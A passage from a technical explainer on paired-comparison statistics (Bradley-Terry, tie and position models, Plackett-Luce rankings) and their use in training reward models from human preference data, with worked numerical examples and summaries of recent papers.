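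An analyst can put the versions' qualities on one scale because the *comparison graph*, the network with items as points and compared pairs as links, is connected. If the judge had compared version 1 only with version 2 and version 3 only with version 4, the analyst could add the same amount to the qualities of both versions 3 and 4 without changing any predicted result. The same problem arises when two judges score no essays in common.

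Estimates can be infinite even when comparisons connect all the items. If A beats B in all 10 of their comparisons and neither is compared with any other item, the likelihood is 0.62 for a gap of 3 and 0.94 for a gap of 5, and it keeps rising towards 1 as the gap grows, so the estimated gap is infinite. The gap between two groups is also infinite when one group wins every comparison with the other, although the analyst can still estimate the gaps within each group. The analyst can add half a win to each side, which turns 10–0 into 10.5–0.5 and gives a gap of log 21, or about 3.0. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* describes software that includes bias-reduced estimation, a more general adjustment. With either adjustment, the size of the estimated gap depends heavily on the adjustment itself, because the data show only that the gap is large.

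### Which pairs to compare

The choice of pairs also governs how precise the estimates are. Take ten items of nearly equal quality and a budget of 900 comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, four ways of spending it give these approximate standard errors:

| Design | Comparisons per linked pair | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: each item against the next | 100 | 0.60 between the two ends |
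| Two groups of five, with one link between them | 43 | 0.41 between most items in different groups |
| Star: one central item against each of the others | 100 | 0.28 between two outer items |
| Every item against every other | 20 | 0.20 between any two |

In the chain, the estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of nine estimated gaps, so their errors accumulate. In the star, any two outer items are only two links apart. When all pairs are compared, each pair has few direct comparisons, but many indirect comparisons through other items supplement them.

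Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give a general version of this result using the *graph Laplacian*. The Laplacian is a table with one row and one column per item. Each diagonal entry is the share of comparisons that involve an item, and each entry off the diagonal is minus the share that a pair receives. For any pattern of errors v in the estimated qualities,

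vᵀLv = Σ (share of comparisons for the pair j, k) × (v_j − v_k)².

If this sum is small, the comparisons barely constrain that pattern of errors. In the chain, for example, errors that rise slowly from one end to the other barely change the difference between neighbours. Among patterns of unit length that average to zero, the one that the comparisons constrain least has a sum equal to λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the table. λ₂ is 0 when the graph is disconnected. Shah and colleagues prove that, for d items and n comparisons, the expected total squared error is at most a constant times d/(λ₂n).

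For the star and for all pairs, the worst-case error grows as d²/n, where d is the number of items and n is the number of comparisons. This is the best rate possible, and it means that doubling the number of items requires four times as many comparisons to keep the total error the same. For the chain and for two groups with a single link, the error grows at least as fast as d³/n. A sparse graph can also achieve the best rate if it is an *expander*, in which every group of up to half the items has many links to the rest. Expanders are therefore useful when there are too many items to compare every pair.

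These bounds hold only when the qualities lie within a known range, because lopsided comparisons give little information about the size of the gap in quality. In the Bradley-Terry model, the information from one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the win probability. A comparison with p = 0.99 therefore gives about 1/25 as much information as one between evenly matched items.

Reward models have to learn from far fewer comparisons per item. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous chatbots. It had 1.7 million comparisons of about 130 chatbots, an average of more than 26,000 per chatbot. In a typical reward model dataset, each answer appears in just one comparison, so N answers form N/2 separate pairs, and the quality of each answer can't be determined from the comparisons alone. A reward model gets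 around this by computing quality from features of the text, so what it learns from one pair affects its estimates for other answers with similar features. This is useful only if the features capture what makes an answer good.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea of connectivity to this setting by measuring how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test data. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, one of the four. The model trained on SHP reached 78.4% accuracy, compared with 74.0% and 74.8% for the models trained on two safety datasets, even though its rewards separated the answers in a pair less widely. SHP also had the highest connectivity with the test data. The model trained on UltraFeedback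 did best, at 82.2%. The datasets also differ in subject matter, so these results cannot isolate the effect of connectivity, and of the two safety datasets, the one with lower connectivity had slightly higher accuracy.

### Ties

Thurstone's law and the Bradley-Terry model require a winner in every comparison. Users of Chatbot Arena can declare a tie, and did in 20.4% of the 1.37 million comparisons that Ameli and colleagues analysed. Two older extensions of the Bradley-Terry model assign ties their own probability.

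The Rao-Kupper model (1967) assumes that a judge cannot distinguish two items if the difference between their impressions is less than a threshold η. This gives

P(i wins) = σ(θ_i − θ_j − η) and P(j wins) = σ(θ_j − θ_i − η),

and a tie takes the remaining probability. The Davidson model (1970) instead treats a tie as a third option with a worth of ν√(π_iπ_j), so that

P(tie) = ν√(π_iπ_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j)).

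In both models, ties become less likely as the gap grows. The models differ in what happens if an analyst ignores the ties. The table applies both models to A and B, whose true gap is 0.6, with η = 0.4 and ν = 0.463 chosen to give the same tie rate.

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Estimated gap if ties are dropped | Estimated gap if a tie is half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 55.0% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
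| Davidson | 52.9% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 0.60 | 0.49 |

Dropping ties is harmless under Davidson's model, because the ratio of A's wins to B's still equals the ratio of their worths. Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates the gap between A and B. Counting a tie as half a win for each side, as earlier analyses of Chatbot Arena did, shrinks the gap under both models.

Neither model fitted the Arena's ties well. With a single tie parameter for all 129 chatbots, the errors in predicting ties exceeded 10%. Some pairs evidently tie more often than their gap in quality would suggest, perhaps because the two chatbots write similar answers. Giving each of the 3,455 observed pairs its own parameter would risk overfitting, so Ameli and colleagues built each pair's threshold from contributions of the two chatbots:

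η_ij = g_i·φ_j + g_j·φ_i.

Here g_i is a short list of numbers estimated for chatbot i, φ_i is a list fixed in advance, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. This *factored tie model* reduced the errors in fitting ties by a factor of about 100. Some of that improvement was expected, because the version used for the main ranking has 20 numbers per chatbot, or 2,580 in all, about three-quarters of the number of pairs. Across 12 models of varying complexity, the top chatbots' ranks were stable, and tie terms affected the rankings less than terms for correlation between chatbots did. Modelling ties therefore seems more important for predicting how often two chatbots will tie than for deciding which chatbot is best.

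### Position

If a judge favours whichever item comes first, the analyst can add a bonus β to that item:

P(first item wins) = σ(θ_first − θ_second + β).

*Paired comparisons with ties*, a note on data from a trial of pain-relief creams, cites a 1977 paper by Davidson and Beaver that extended Bradley-Terry to order effects. With a gap of 0.6 between A and B and a bonus of β = 0.4 for the item shown first, A beats B with probability σ(1.0) = 73% when A comes first and σ(0.2) = 55% when it comes second. If A always came first, an analyst who didn't know β could not distinguish this case from a gap of 1.0 with no bonus, since both give 73%. The analyst could distinguish them by presenting the pair in both orders.

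Averaging the two win rates gives 64.0%, slightly less than the unbiased 64.6%. The bias is equal and opposite in log-odds, but σ is curved, so it doesn't cancel exactly in probabilities. Averaging the log-odds, 1.0 and 0.2, gives the true gap of 0.6. The choice of average makes little difference when the bonus is small, but with β = 2 the average win rate falls to 56.4%, from which an analyst would infer a gap of only 0.26.

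A judge with no position bias can still change preference when the order of the items is reversed. If the two verdicts are independent, A and B would each win once in 45.8% of such pairs of comparisons with no position bias, and in 47.7% with β = 0.4. Better evidence of bias is that the first item wins more than half of the comparisons across both orders. With β = 0.4, it wins 59%.

### When no set of qualities fits

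All these models assume that a single number per item explains every comparison. In Bradley-Terry, this forces the log-odds to add up. If A beats B with log-odds of 0.6 and B beats C with log-odds of 0.6, then A must beat C with log-odds of 1.2. Real judgments can break this rule. A judge might prefer A to B for its correct steps and B to C for its correct answer, but prefer C to A because C is easier to read. These three preferences form a *cycle*.

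The following three sets of results, with 100 comparisons per pair, all give A 142 wins, B 100 and C 58.

| | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | Misfit (chi-square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 65 | 65 | 77 | 0.01 |
| Ordered but inconsistent | 77 | 77 | 65 | 21.5 |
| Cycle | 95 | 95 | 47 | 132 |

Because the totals are the same, Bradley-Terry gives the same estimates for all three: 0.61, 0 and −0.61. For the cycle, it predicts that A beats C 77% of the time, but C won most of those comparisons. This problem is not visible in the estimates alone, but it is in the last column, which measures how far the actual results are from the predicted ones. If the model were right, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

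The middle row shows that a model can fail even when the majority verdicts contain no cycle. The majorities agree on the order A, B, C, but A beats C less often than A beats B. This violates *strong stochastic transitivity*, a condition used by Ameli and colleagues, which requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C. Any model in which the win probability rises with the difference in quality meets this condition, so replacing Bradley-Terry with Thurstone's Case V would not help.

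In the taste test, the chi-square statistic was 2.0 with 2 degrees of freedom, which gives no reason to doubt the model. Bradley reports that the model usually fitted his data on food and consumer products. When it didn't, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have changed what people paid attention to when comparing them. The model can also fit poorly when an analyst pools verdicts from people who want different things.

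Pukdee and colleagues therefore start from the probability that one item in a pair beats the other, which exists whether or not the items have latent qualities. They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting finds the set of consistent probabilities closest to the true ones. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the fitted probabilities predict verdicts than the true ones would. Each pair counts in proportion to how often the judge compares it.

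Because of this weighting, the fitted order can depend on how often each pair is compared. In the cycle, suppose the true probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.47. With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted gap between neighbouring items is 0.61. If the judge compares A with C ten times as often as the other pairs, the gap falls to 0.03. If the ratio is above 15, the fitted order reverses to C, B, A, although no win probability has changed. The choice of pairs affects the precision of the estimates whether or not the model is right, but it affects the values they converge to only when the model is wrong.

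Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on two synthetic sets of win probabilities with the same closest Bradley-Terry scores. Only one set followed the Bradley-Terry model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the estimated scores approached the same target for both sets. The average error in the win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the other. More data would not remove the part of the error that comes from using the wrong model.

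They also identify one way of collecting data that lets a Bradley-Terry model represent the win probabilities exactly, which is to draw the winning and losing answers to a prompt from two independent sources. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. A developer who takes "good" answers from a strong system and "bad" ones from a weak system would meet this condition. The model would fit well, but the score would measure how typical an answer is of the strong system, including habits of style that have nothing to do with quality.

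### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue that many uses of a reward model don't need accurate win probabilities. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward will choose the same answer whether the rewards are 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2 or 100, 3 and 2. Only the order of the rewards affects the choice, so the reward model only needs to be *order-consistent*, meaning that it ranks answers by their true quality.

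They propose a simpler training method on this basis. They train a classifier to predict from a single answer whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the reward. The classifier estimates an answer's chance of beating a typical opponent, whereas Bradley-Terry estimates its chance of beating a particular one. The classifier's estimate depends on which opponents the answer was paired with, so an average answer could get a high reward if the training data paired it mostly with poor ones.

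The order of the rewards is enough to choose the best of several answers to one prompt. Predicting how often A beats B also requires the sizes of the gaps between rewards. So does any decision that averages rewards, because changing the gaps without changing the order can change which system has the higher average, as it did with grades.

The spacing of rewards can matter during training for the same reason. Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, and developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Doubling every reward preserves their order but halves the relative weight of the penalty, so the trained model can behave differently.

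The argument about order also depends on there being a true order. Sun and colleagues assume that every answer has a fixed utility and that annotators are more likely to choose correctly between two answers when their utilities differ more. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, every order of the three contradicts at least one majority verdict, and the developer has to decide which verdict to override.

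## What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons determine only differences in quality, so a judge can rank a hundred answers without revealing whether any of them is worth using. Ordinary comparison data also leave out how much a win on one prompt matters compared with a win on another, and whether a divided vote comes from noise or from people who want different things. An analyst can recover each of these with extra data or an assumption about the noise, though some of the assumptions are hard to check.

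### Whether any answer is good enough

The missing level causes trouble in *best-of-N sampling*, where a developer generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. If all N answers are bad, the developer gets the least bad one. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by letting annotators reject every answer on offer. They give rejection a reward of 0 and model the choice as

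P(choose answer i) = e^(R_i) / (1 + Σ e^(R_j)),

where R_i is the answer's quality minus the annotators' threshold for accepting an answer to that prompt. The probability of rejecting everything has the same denominator but a numerator of 1. Dividing the first probability by the second therefore leaves e^(R_i), and its logarithm is R_i itself, with no arbitrary constant.

Answers A and B from the algebra problem have qualities 1.0 and 0.4. If the threshold is 0.7, annotators choose A 44% of the time, choose B 24% of the time and reject both 32% of the time. If both answers were 2 units worse, these figures would be 14%, 8% and 78%. Annotators choose A 1.8 times as often as B in both cases, so the drop is detectable only because they can reject both answers.

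The training data has to keep the original share of rejections. Suppose annotators reject everything 60% of the time and choose each of two answers 20% of the time, and a developer discards rejections until all three outcomes are equally common. Every estimated reward then rises by log 3, or about 1.1, and some unacceptable answers appear acceptable. Rho and Lee also point to HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset whose annotators could mark both answers as invalid. Its creators removed those pairs before training, which discarded the information about reward level.

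Knowing where the threshold lies doesn't prevent errors near it. Rho and Lee tested a small language model that continued film reviews, using simulated annotators and treating a sentiment classifier's score as the true quality. On 1,000 prompts, their reward model accepted 104 unacceptable answers when there was one answer per prompt and 210 when it chose the best of 32. The reward model had already learned from rejections, so a missing zero point can't explain the increase. Choosing the highest of 32 noisy estimates favours answers that the model overrates. Raising the pass mark to 0.60 after 16 answers and 0.75 after 32 cut the number to 63, while the average true quality fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

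A reference item of known quality can also fix the level. *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026) adds a reference to its comparisons of light field images, which record the direction of light as well as its brightness. In the Bradley-Terry model, an item that beats the reference 62% of the time is 0.5 units better than it, and one reference fixes the level of every item connected to it through comparisons. The reference should be close in quality to the other items, because comparisons that one item nearly always wins give little information about the size of the gap.

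Scores offer a third route. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, treat a thumbs-up as a win against an invisible threshold θ₀:

P(thumbs-up for i) = Φ(β₀(θ_i − θ₀)) and P(i beats j) = Φ(β₁(θ_i − θ_j)).

Here β₀ measures the precision of ratings and β₁ measures the precision of comparisons. Both formulas contain the same item qualities, so one rating can affect the estimates for many items. For example, if A has beaten B, a thumbs-up for B also raises the estimate for A. The unit of quality is still a convention, as it is with comparisons alone, and an item's level is its distance from the raters' threshold.

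Scores with more than two values need a conversion between points and comparison units. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) assumes a straight-line relationship and estimates the line and the qualities together. *LEHA-CVQAD* (2025), a dataset of compressed videos, adapts an earlier method of this kind to the Bradley-Terry model. As a rough illustration, suppose comparisons put A, B and C at 0.6, 0 and −0.6, and a judge scores A at 8 and C at 3. A gap of 1.2 units then corresponds to 5 points, so B's predicted score is 5.5. (The judge in the original example gave it 5.)

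If the judge is 2 points too strict, A and C get 6 and 1, and B's predicted score drops to 3.5. More comparisons wouldn't reveal the error, because they don't measure level. A joint model therefore takes its level, and any bias in it, from the scores. The format of the data also limits which joint model an analyst can use. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) describes Mallows-Binomial, a joint model for rankings and scores that cannot handle pairwise comparisons or judges who see different sets of items.

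Some decisions don't require knowing the overall level of quality. Goldberger and Rudi want to find the best few items in a pool, and the pool's average quality doesn't affect which items those are. Their first method for choosing the next judgment gave ratings credit for reducing uncertainty about this average. That favoured ratings unfairly, and they had to correct it.

### How much each prompt matters

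A developer choosing between two language models doesn't need to know the absolute level of response quality on each prompt. Both models answer the same prompts, so adding a constant to the quality of every response to one prompt raises both totals equally. But the developer needs quality to be measured in the same unit on every prompt, because they may have to weigh a large gain on one prompt against a small loss on another.

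Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method can always find the best model from comparisons alone. Their proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose models X and Y give different answers only to a medical question and a request for a recipe. Two developers agree that X's medical answer is better and that Y's recipe is better, but they care about these differences to different degrees:

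| | Advantage of X on the medical question | Advantage of Y on the recipe | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 | 5 | 1 | X |
| Developer 2 | 1 | 5 | Y |

Both developers give the same verdict on every pair of answers. Any training method that receives only these verdicts gets identical data from both, so it must choose the same model for both and will be wrong for one of them.

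The proof assumes that each verdict records the developer's preference without noise, so repeating a comparison adds no information. If verdicts are noisy, how often a developer chooses an answer can reveal how strongly they prefer it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, Developer 1 would choose X's medical answer 99.3% of the time and Y's recipe 73.1% of the time, while Developer 2's percentages would be reversed. With enough repeated comparisons, an analyst could tell the two developers apart and pick the right model for each.

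This reply works only if the noise has a known form and is the same size on both prompts. Suppose Developer 2's noise is one-fifth of the standard size on the medical question and five times the standard size on the recipe. Developer 2's win rates are then 99.3% and 73.1%, the same as Developer 1's. Comparisons within each prompt can't distinguish the two developers, because they determine only the ratio of quality gaps to noise. Checking whether Bradley-Terry fits each prompt wouldn't help, since the model could fit both prompts perfectly.

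Some evidence supports equal noise among items of a similar kind. Bradley found that his model usually fitted comparisons of consumer products. Goldberger and Rudi cite work by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues in which a single quality scale fitted both people's ratings and their comparisons once the two formats had different precisions. Neither result shows that noise is equal across very different prompts, such as a medical question and a request for a recipe.

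Whitfill and Slocum give a reason to doubt that win rates show how much better one answer is than another. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to an otherwise identical answer with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The win rates are almost the same, although the second difference matters far more. Thurstone's model can account for this. Two nearly identical answers make highly correlated impressions, so most of the noise cancels when a judge compares them. If each impression has a standard deviation of 1 and the correlation is 0.98, a gap of 0.4 between the average impressions gives a win rate of 97.7%. With no correlation, the same win rate requires a gap of about 2.8, seven times as large.

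*Elo-Evolve* (2026) provides some evidence that noise varies, though across quality gaps rather than prompts. When two answers differed in quality by 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, an AI judge chose the better one 55.1%, 63.5%, 64.4% and 56.2% of the time. Under Thurstone's model, these results imply noise of 7.85, 5.80, 8.13 and 25.53. If the noise at a gap of 4 had been the same as at a gap of 3, accuracy would have been about 69%. Chance could explain part of the drop, since only 53 pairs had a gap of 4, and so could errors in the original quality labels.

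Most preference datasets contain only one verdict per pair, so even with equal noise, a reward model's estimate of preference strength also depends on which pairs it treats as similar.

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. A payment measures how much better one answer is than the other, not how good either one is, but it puts the gaps on different prompts in the same unit. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 hypothetical payments, each of which reportedly took 6 to 10% longer than choosing a winner. To make annotators comparable, the method divides each person's payments by the standard deviation of that person's payments. This assumes that everyone's preferences have the same spread, so someone who cares little about the differences counts as much as someone who cares a great deal.

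The payments were more tightly concentrated than a logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against Bradley-Terry. But Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise in repeated judgments of the same pair. It doesn't restrict how the gaps vary from one pair to another, so the shape of the payment distribution doesn't test that assumption.

In their most direct experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for annotators to say which model they preferred overall. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, with a version that fits the payments. DPO selected the preferred model in 83.3% of 401 cases, and the payment version did so in 90.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the payment version was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%,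 counting either choice as right when the annotator liked both models equally. Comparisons alone therefore usually selected the preferred model, even though the theorem shows that they can't guarantee it. Because the same people supplied the payments and the final preferences, the experiment doesn't show how well one person's payments predict what someone else wants.

In a larger test, Whitfill and Slocum trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real payments. On held-out pairs, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.1% for DPO and 51.6% for the payment version). Weighting each pair by its payment widened the gap to 52.8% for DPO and 56.7% for the payment version, but DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. One would expect this pattern if payments shift effort towards the prompts that matter most. On Arena-Hard, the win rate against GPT-4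 was 3.8% for DPO and 5.9% for the payment version. In a simulation, the payment version achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO, but it relied on a reward model for exact gaps, which human annotators cannot provide.

### Why people disagree

The next problem arises even on a single prompt. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B by 1 unit, 40% prefer B to A by 3 units, and everyone always chooses their favourite. A wins 60% of comparisons, but the average preference is

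0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6,

so the mean favours B by 0.6. If A's supporters instead preferred it by 3 units and B's supporters preferred theirs by 1, A would still win 60% of comparisons, but the mean would favour A by 1.4. Nobody can tell these two populations apart from anonymous verdicts.

Noise in annotators' choices gives some information about the strength of their preferences, but not enough to determine the ranking by mean. With Bradley-Terry noise and the original strengths, A wins only 45.8% of comparisons, so the majority verdict agrees with the mean. If everyone's preferences are twice as strong, A wins 52.9%, even though the mean favours B by 1.2. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.12 would produce the same win rate. A win probability cannot exceed 100%, so once someone almost always chooses B, a stronger preference for B barely changes the data. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany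 and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, that if groups of annotators have different preferences, no method can reliably learn the ranking by mean from anonymous comparisons, whatever continuous noise model the annotators follow.

Fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to such data ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to an opponent drawn at random from the dataset. The model's ranking matches the Borda ranking because the fitted model reproduces each answer's overall win rate, and a higher estimated quality always means a higher predicted win rate against the same mix of opponents. Shirali and colleagues adapt this result from work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, and show that it also holds for DPO.

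The Borda count can favour an answer that nobody likes much. In one of their examples, three equal groups judge summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest mean but beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it has the highest Borda count.

The ranking here depends on which opponents the dataset contains, as it does with cyclic preferences. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, with two equal groups and three answers, the second answer has a higher mean than the first (5.0 against 4.5). The Borda ranking puts the second answer ahead of the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled answers, but puts the first ahead when the third makes up 4%. Developers often shape the mix of opponents themselves, for example by generating N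 answers and pairing the best with a random one or with the worst. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) argues that a larger N yields better winners but doesn't necessarily improve such data, because the learned reward depends on which comparisons are available.

Shirali and colleagues examined how often this could matter, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated each political group's preferences from its answers and calculated the Borda ranking for different mixes of competing options. The ranking could change on 306 questions (20%), and the top option could change on 136. The respondents never compared options in pairs, so these results come from a choice model, but they show that the problem can arise with preferences estimated from real survey answers.

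Finding the mean requires information about who gave each verdict. Suppose there are five equal groups, three of which prefer A by 1 and two of which prefer B by 3, and one person from each group compares the answers. With independent Bradley-Terry noise, the odds that all five choose A rather than all five choosing B are

e^(1 + 1 + 1 − 3 − 3) = e^(−3).

Dividing the exponent by 5 gives −0.6, exactly the mean. Shirali and colleagues use this to build a training method that learns the mean from unanimous panels. The method discards most of the data, because only 1.9% of panels in this example would be unanimous. They prove that, with more than three groups, any method that trains the language model directly on comparisons, as DPO does, must discard the panels that disagree in order to learn the mean. Training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the rewards avoids discarding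 them but takes more compute.

Two verdicts from the same person are easier to collect, and they let an analyst estimate how much preferences vary and make a partial, approximate correction to DPO. In a test with three simulated groups that preferred long, short or medium-length text, the unanimous method raised a reward model's agreement with the true mean from 89.6% to 93.9%. The simulation redrew verdicts until the groups agreed, so this gain doesn't account for the data lost by discarding panels that disagree.

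All of these methods measure the strength of a person's preferences relative to the noise in their answers, so someone who answers erratically appears to have weak preferences even if the outcome matters a great deal to them. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that whether to target the mean is a social and political choice.

An analyst may want to know something simpler, namely whether a divided vote reflects lasting disagreement at all. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, describe three populations that all split 50–50 when they have to choose between A and B:

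| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their own earlier answer | People abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone considers A and B tied | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous forced choices look identical in all three cases. A lopsided vote can be ambiguous too. A 70–30 split could come from a population in which everyone prefers A 70% of the time, or from one in which 40% always prefer A and the other 60% see a tie and toss a coin.

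Asking the same annotator twice isolates the stable part of the disagreement. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, each annotator has an average answer, m, over many repetitions. Saravanan and colleagues define stable disagreement as the variance of m across annotators. The product of two answers is +1 if they agree and −1 if they don't. Its average is the mean of m² when both answers come from one person and the square of the mean of m when they come from different people, so the difference between these averages is the variance of m. Each disagreement lowers the product by 2, so stable disagreement equals the disagreement rate across annotators minus the rate within annotators, times 2. In the table, this gives 0, 1 and 0.

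An abstain option shows the share of ties, which separates the first population from the third but not from the second. Distinguishing all three takes both repeated comparisons and abstentions. Even together, these don't show how strongly people hold their preferences. In the 60–40 example without noise, two people disagree 48% of the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so stable disagreement is 0.96 whether A's supporters or B's supporters care more. Saravanan and colleagues also cite work in which rankings help to identify groups with different preferences.

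Their results require that repeated answers be independent given the annotator's stable preferences, and memory can easily break that independence. If people in the first population remember and repeat their earlier answer half the time, they contradict themselves in only 25% of repeats, and the analyst estimates stable disagreement of 0.5 where there is none. The model also assumes that people who see a tie toss a fair coin when forced to choose, and that offering an abstain option doesn't change anyone's underlying opinion. An abstention might mean a tie, a refusal to answer or a belief that the items can't be compared. Stable disagreement could come from different readings of the instructions rather than different values.

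Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data generated from the same model. With 512 anonymous verdicts per question, a rule for distinguishing noise, stable disagreement and ties did little better than guessing. Adding repeats and abstentions allowed it to identify all three. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show that real annotators behave as the model assumes. The extra data could be expensive, since 64 repeated pairs on one question still leave a standard error of about 0.125 when people answer at random. Saravanan and colleagues envisage collecting repeats for only a subset of the data, but each estimate applies to a single question. Extending the estimates to the remaining questions would require a further assumption about how similar the questions are.

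## Rankings of three or more items

Comparing three answers in pairs takes three judgments, but ranking them takes only one. A ranking can't contain a cycle, because nobody can put A above B, B above C and C above A in the same list. The usual model for rankings is Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices.

### Repeated choice of the best remaining item

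In the Plackett-Luce model, the judge picks the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain, and so on to the end of the list. At each stage, the probability of picking an item is its worth, e^θ, divided by the total worth of the items still available. Answers A, B and C have latent qualities of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2, so their worths are 2.72, 1.49 and 0.82, and

P(A, B, C) = 2.72/(2.72 + 1.49 + 0.82) × 1.49/(1.49 + 0.82) = 0.541 × 0.646 = 0.349.

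The same calculation gives the other five orders:

| A, B, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | C, A, B | B, C, A | C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.9% | 22.8% | 19.2% | 10.5% | 6.9% | 5.8% |

A is above B in three of these orders. Their probabilities add up to 64.6%, which is also the Bradley-Terry probability that A beats B. Han and Xu (2023) call this property internal consistency in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*. It lets an analyst combine pairwise comparisons and rankings of different lengths in one model. Like pairwise comparisons, rankings determine only differences in quality.

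The probability of a ranking depends on whether the judge picks from the best down or the worst up. Under Plackett-Luce, where the judge picks from the best down, C comes last 57.7% of the time. If the judge instead repeatedly removed the worst item, with probability proportional to e^(−θ), C would come last 54.1% of the time. The results differ because the Gumbel noise behind the model has a longer upper tail, so a poor item is more likely to look excellent by accident than an excellent one is to look poor.

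### The assumption about other items

Under Plackett-Luce, a judge is e^0.6 ≈ 1.82 times as likely to pick A as B, whatever else is on the list. Luce proposed this assumption in 1959, and economists call it the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) repeats a well-known counterexample. Travellers choose among a blue bus and two red buses from different manufacturers. Half prefer red buses to blue ones, and travellers are evenly split between the two red buses. Since every pair splits 50–50, the model gives all three buses the same worth and predicts that two-thirds of travellers will choose a red bus. But the true share is still half, because adding a second red bus gives nobody who prefers blue a reason to switch.

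Developers can easily create the same problem by sampling several answers from one language model, because some may be near copies. Suppose a list contains A, B and a paraphrase of B with the same quality. The ranking model predicts that A will come first 47.7% of the time. If judges treat B and its paraphrase as one answer, A will still come first about 64.6% of the time. An analyst can test the model's assumption by checking whether the ratio of first choices for A and B changes when a third item is added. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite earlier work in which many datasets violated the assumption.

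### Splitting rankings into pairs

Analysts often convert rankings into pairwise comparisons, a step called *rank-breaking*, so that they can use Bradley-Terry software. A ranking of four items gives six pairs, but they aren't independent. If A is above B and B is above C, A has to be above C. If a judge compared our three answers in separate, independent pairs, 19% of the sets of three verdicts would form a cycle, whereas a ranking never produces one.

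Treating the pairs from a ranking as independent comparisons makes the results look too precise. For example, 100 rankings of four items of nearly equal quality produce 600 pairs. If these were independent, the standard error for the gap between two items would be 0.14, but the true standard error is 0.18. The six pairs from each ranking provide only as much information as 3.6 independent comparisons. The 45 pairs from a ranking of ten items provide as much as about 12.

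The estimated qualities are still *consistent*, meaning that they converge on the true ones as rankings accumulate, because each pair on its own follows Bradley-Terry. Han and Xu prove that this holds under Plackett-Luce even as the number of items grows, provided the qualities stay within a fixed range and the rankings connect the items well enough. Splitting also loses little precision. Using the full Plackett-Luce likelihood instead reduces the variance of an estimated gap by 6% for four items of nearly equal quality and by 13% for ten.

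These results apply when the analyst keeps every pair. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, by Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, covers what happens when the analyst keeps only some pairs. The table compares four ways of splitting an unlimited number of rankings of A, B and C into pairs, where both true gaps are 0.6.

| Pairs kept | Estimated gap, A to B | Estimated gap, B to C |
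|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Top item against each of the others | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Neighbours in the ranking | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Bottom item against each of the others | 0.85 | 0.67 |

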